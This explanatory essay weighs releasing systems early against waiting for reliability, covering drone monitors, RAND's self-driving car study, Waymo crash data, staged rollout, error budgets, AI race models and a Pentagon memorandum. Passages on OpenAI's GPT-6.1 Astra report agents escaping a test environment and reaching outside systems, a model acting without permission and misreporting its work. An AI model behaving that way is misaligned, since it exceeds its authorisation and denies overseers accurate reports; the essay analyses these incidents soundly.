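The harm from delay depends on what people use in the meantime. Suppose 100 drones a month lose a motor, an unsafe landing is as bad as 50 parachute descents, and every drone currently opens its parachute at once. The fast site selector with its monitor would cut the average loss per emergency from 1 descent to about 0.11. Six more months of work would raise the share of unsafe choices that the monitor catches from 90% to 99%, cutting the loss to about 0.06. Waiting those six months would add losses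 equivalent to 535 descents, and the better monitor would then save only about 4.4 a month. Even if the operator could never upgrade drones already in service, the better monitor would take ten years to make up for the delay.

Now suppose that remote pilots already choose the landing sites, with an average loss of 0.12. Six months of delay would then mean losing only about 7 descents, and the better monitor would make up for that in less than two months. If later upgrades are impossible, the operator should wait.

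A better estimate is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. If the monitor turned out to catch 50% of unsafe choices instead of 90%, the average loss would be about 0.30. That is still much better than always opening the parachute but much worse than relying on the remote pilots, so only the operator with remote pilots has a good reason to delay the release.

### RAND's case for early release

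In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated the cost of delay for automated cars in *The Enemy of Good*. They compared allowing the cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of their scenarios for the United States:

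| | Release when slightly safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Year the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures for autonomous vehicles. They concluded that early release saved more lives in nearly all conditions over the short term, and in every combination they explored over the long term, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

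In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) explain that users of the model supply their own assumptions about how fast the cars will spread and improve, how much more people will travel, and whether owners can upgrade old cars. The model then calculates the deaths that would follow from those assumptions, so these results are not forecasts.

One important assumption is that early use speeds up improvement, because the cars learn from the miles they drive. RAND's earlier essay *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) went further, suggesting that releasing cars slightly less safe than human drivers might save lives overall if the cars improved fast enough.

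In the two scenarios above, however, starting 20 years earlier matters far more than learning faster. If the cars' share of miles rises steadily and annual road deaths without them would stay constant, a rough calculation shows that early release prevents about 21 years' worth of deaths by 2070, while waiting prevents about 11. Early release would still prevent about 20.5 years' worth if the early cars took until 2040 to become 90% safer, the same year as in the other scenario. The cars do have to improve eventually, because they would prevent only 2.4 years' worth if they stayed just 10% safer.

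The scenarios also assume that early crashes do not turn the public against the cars. In RAND's article, Kalra acknowledged that a major backlash "could grind the industry to a halt" and potentially cause the greatest loss of life. Suppose a crash soon after release stopped all use for 25 years, and the cars then returned 90% safer but spread as slowly as in the early scenario. Early release would then prevent only about 5.6 years' worth of deaths. By this rough calculation, early release would still be better on average than waiting unless the chance of such a halt were above about two thirds. Kalra thought the best policy probably lay somewhere between the two scenarios.

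Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, when RAND published the report. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for had influenced it.

### Objections to counting total deaths

Phil Koopman, a specialist in vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that a lower death toll can hide an unacceptable pattern. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights. He expects the children's deaths would dominate public debate, and thinks this would be reasonable.

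*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of a technology that saves people in cars but kills more cyclists. A cyclist who never rides in an automated car would face more risk for other people's benefit. Koopman would therefore require a car to meet several conditions at once, including no worse overall harm than comparable human driving, no substantial increase in risk for any group, and obedience to traffic laws. These conditions address unfair risks well, but each extra one may delay release while people continue to die in ordinary crashes.

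Safety per mile can also mislead. If automated cars are 10% safer and people respond by travelling 11% further, the number of deaths stays about the same. RAND's model can include this effect, but somebody has to guess its size.

Regulators would also struggle to apply a 10% rule. Kalra and Paddock estimated that confirming even a 20% improvement would take 11 billion test miles, so nobody could realistically confirm a 10% reduction in deaths before release. Koopman adds that every software update can weaken the evidence from earlier miles. A rule that requires cars to be much safer would be easier to check, and counting lives leaves out this argument for a stricter standard.

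### What later experience adds

RAND's early scenario did not happen. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, and companies instead introduced small taxi fleets in a few cities. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, including 50 million in the latest quarter. Those 50 million miles are less than 0.01% of American driving that quarter.

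Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries in five urban areas than human drivers would have had. A more independent study, by a research body that American insurers fund, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

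Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Deaths are also still too rare to compare. At the 2013 American average, about three people would have died in 271 million miles of human driving.

These results support releasing automated cars in limited areas. They are weak evidence for selling cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers, because Waymo's advantage is much larger.

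The evidence on backlash against robotaxis is mixed, since it ended one company's service but did not stop the industry. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023), an analysis of public comments on robotaxis in San Francisco, found complaints about erratic driving and blocked emergency vehicles. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. Waymo kept expanding, although Infobae reports that some of the largest American cities are still reluctant to allow it.

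### Staged release, restricted tasks and rollback

A designer can often release part of a system now and the rest later. In a *staged release*, a small share of users receive the new version first, and the share grows only if the results are good.

Suppose that a service handles a million requests a day, and a new version makes a serious error once in 10,000 requests. If the company sends 1% of requests to the new version for three days, it will make about three errors, and there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the company sent it every request, it would make about 300 errors in the same time. But for an error that occurs once in a million requests, the 1% stage would have to last 300 days to give the same 95% chance, so a short stage gives little protection against rare errors.

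The company also has to recognise the errors when they happen. A two-week trial would not reveal a security flaw left by a coding agent that attackers discover six months later. David Harkey, the IIHS's president, has warned that current American data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of automated cars.

Designers can also release the system only for certain tasks, just as a self-driving car is limited to its operational design domain. They can then withdraw a single task after release. In May 2026, Waymo paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. It did not have to stop driving on other streets.

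*Rollback* means returning to the previous version when the new one fails. The old version has to remain available and work with any data the new one has changed. People also have to act quickly, because an agent can take many actions before it is stopped. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September 2026, when an agent that was meant to work offline during training reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later.

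### Error budgets

Teams that run online services often disagree about when to release a new version, because some members want new features and others want fewer failures. They can settle this in advance by choosing a reliability target and treating the failures it permits as an *error budget*. The team can then release changes until the budget is used up.

Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of failure:

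| Target over 30 days | Failure allowed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes |

If an update breaks the service for all users for an hour, the team exceeds its budget and stops releasing new versions until the failure is more than 30 days old. If only 1% of users have the update, the same failure uses 0.6 minutes of the budget, and the team can fix the update and try again. Staged release therefore lets a team make many more changes within the same budget.

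A team that uses only two minutes of its 43-minute budget every month could probably release new versions sooner. But with a 99.99% target, an engineer who takes five minutes to respond to an alarm has already exceeded the month's budget, so the rollback has to be automatic.

For an AI agent, a team can count tasks instead of minutes. An agent that handles 50,000 refunds a month can get 50 wrong and still meet a target of 99.9%. But a $5 mistake and a $5,000 mistake count the same, so the team would need a separate limit for large ones.

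### When a failure cannot be undone

All these tools work only if the system survives its early failures and its developers can learn from them. An error budget of 43 minutes is useless for a drone's flight controls, because the drone would crash within the first minute of a failure. The designer of such a system has to show before release that failures are rare enough, or give the critical task to a simpler component that testers can check.

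Some releases cannot be undone. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall copies others have downloaded. If it wants to stage the release, it has to do so before publishing the weights, for example by first offering the model through its own servers.

A severe failure can also happen before release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* recounts that OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Delaying release does not prevent harm from testing, so tests need their own limits.

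Failures that are small individually can cause serious harm when they occur across a whole fleet. If a million cars receive the same faulty update overnight, a rollback the next afternoon won't prevent crashes that morning. Releasing the update in stages helps, provided that the first cars to receive it meet the conditions that trigger the fault.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was more capable than its predecessor but less dependable in some respects. The company had planned to release it in October for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, but dropped the plan after internal tests, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. OpenAI offered the less capable GPT-6.1 Sol instead.

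GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing difficult tasks. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", in which a model stops before the work is complete. But the new model sometimes continued without asking the user's permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also reported what it had done less accurately.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and communicating with the user about its work.

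The trade-off may be hard to avoid because the same tendency can help or harm. An agent that looks for another way when a password fails will finish more tasks, but it will also get around more intentional barriers. Inaccurate reports make this worse, since a user who believes the agent stayed within its limits has no reason to undo what it did.

Suppose the old model completes 700 of 1,000 tasks and exceeds its authority in one, while the new model completes 800 and exceeds its authority in five. Releasing the new model is worthwhile only if each additional violation is less bad than leaving 25 tasks unfinished. That might be true if a violation means opening the wrong document, but not if it means deleting a customer's database.

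OpenAI's public statements gave no such figures, so outsiders cannot check whether it chose the right threshold. Waiting hurt OpenAI less than it would have hurt a company with nothing else to offer, because customers could keep using its other models. Those models carry risks too. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the already released GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

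OpenAI plans to investigate why the new model became worse at staying within its limits, and to keep refining the model. Delaying the release without doing this work would not help, since the tests had already revealed the problem.

### Pressure from competitors

A company that waits may lose customers to a rival that releases sooner. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of how such pressure affects safety. Their model concerns a race to build AI powerful enough to transform society, in which coming second is worth little. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model.

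Each company has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The company with the highest capability minus safety wins, and then avoids disaster with probability s. A company's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, when a company does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

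Suppose that all the companies know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the runner-up must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, so the safest level the leader can afford is

s = Δ/e

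or 1 if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance is 60%, and at 0.2 or below there is no risk at all.

More competitors make the race more dangerous because the leader's advantage tends to be smaller. If each company's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two companies and 83% with five. Knowing the companies' capabilities can also increase the danger. If the two companies chose their safety levels without knowing either capability, the chance of disaster would be 50% instead of 67%, because a close race would no longer push safety towards zero.

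*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two companies choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. This model leads to a different conclusion about secrecy. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, presumably because neither company can tell whether the other is keeping to it. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slower pace in September 2026, and a company may reasonably want this but hesitate to slow down alone.

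*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the effect of rivalry. People who were losing a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's previous choice. A laboratory game is weak evidence of what a company's directors would do, but this one suggests that the danger may come from the runner-up as well as the leader.

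Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model probably exaggerates the pressure on an ordinary product release. A company that releases a product two months late can still sell it, and customers can switch back. The model also assumes that safety always slows development. If customers prefer an agent that stays within its limits, making it more dependable may help the company compete.

### The military dispute over speed and reliability

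The Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, treated military AI as a race in a strategy memorandum of 9 January. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

His main reason is that an enemy will use AI too, so a delay can lead to lost battles and deaths. He also argues, much as RAND did about cars, that systems improve with use, so troops should try new ones in the field and report back within days. Developers could then update the systems faster than an enemy can adapt. Commercial models improve so quickly that a force that takes a year to approve each one will always be using an old model.

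The memorandum therefore calls for the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law, and Hegseth wants to remove barriers including some testing and certification. In a speech reported by Air University, he said that such obstacles were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

Anthropic made the opposing case in February 2026, when it refused to drop its ban on using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough for this and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and he supported many other military uses of AI.

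The two sides disagree partly about what happens after a mistake. If a supply-planning agent orders the wrong parts, staff can cancel the order and the developers can fix the agent, but nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong building. If a model misidentifies one target in 1,000, using it on 5,000 targets would lead to about five wrong strikes, however quickly its developers updated it afterwards.

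The 30-day limit also leaves little time to find such errors. Even if a thousand test rigs ran all month without a failure, that would show only that the failure rate was below about four per million hours, and installing the model takes up part of the month. The department will measure how fast it deploys systems, how much people use them and how they affect missions, but the memorandum includes no separate measure of how often they fail.

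Hegseth's argument is still serious, because a dependable weapon is useless if it arrives after the war. But moving faster does not always give a military advantage, since an unreliable weapon can also lose a battle. Neither the memorandum nor Amodei's argument includes an estimate of how many lives would be lost to delay or unreliability.

The memorandum requires programme managers to build systems from replaceable parts, which should make it easier to remove a bad model as well as install a new one. Managers could then adopt new models for paperwork and logistics within 30 days, and take longer over models that help to choose targets. The memorandum sets the same deadline for both, although one of its projects would use AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks.
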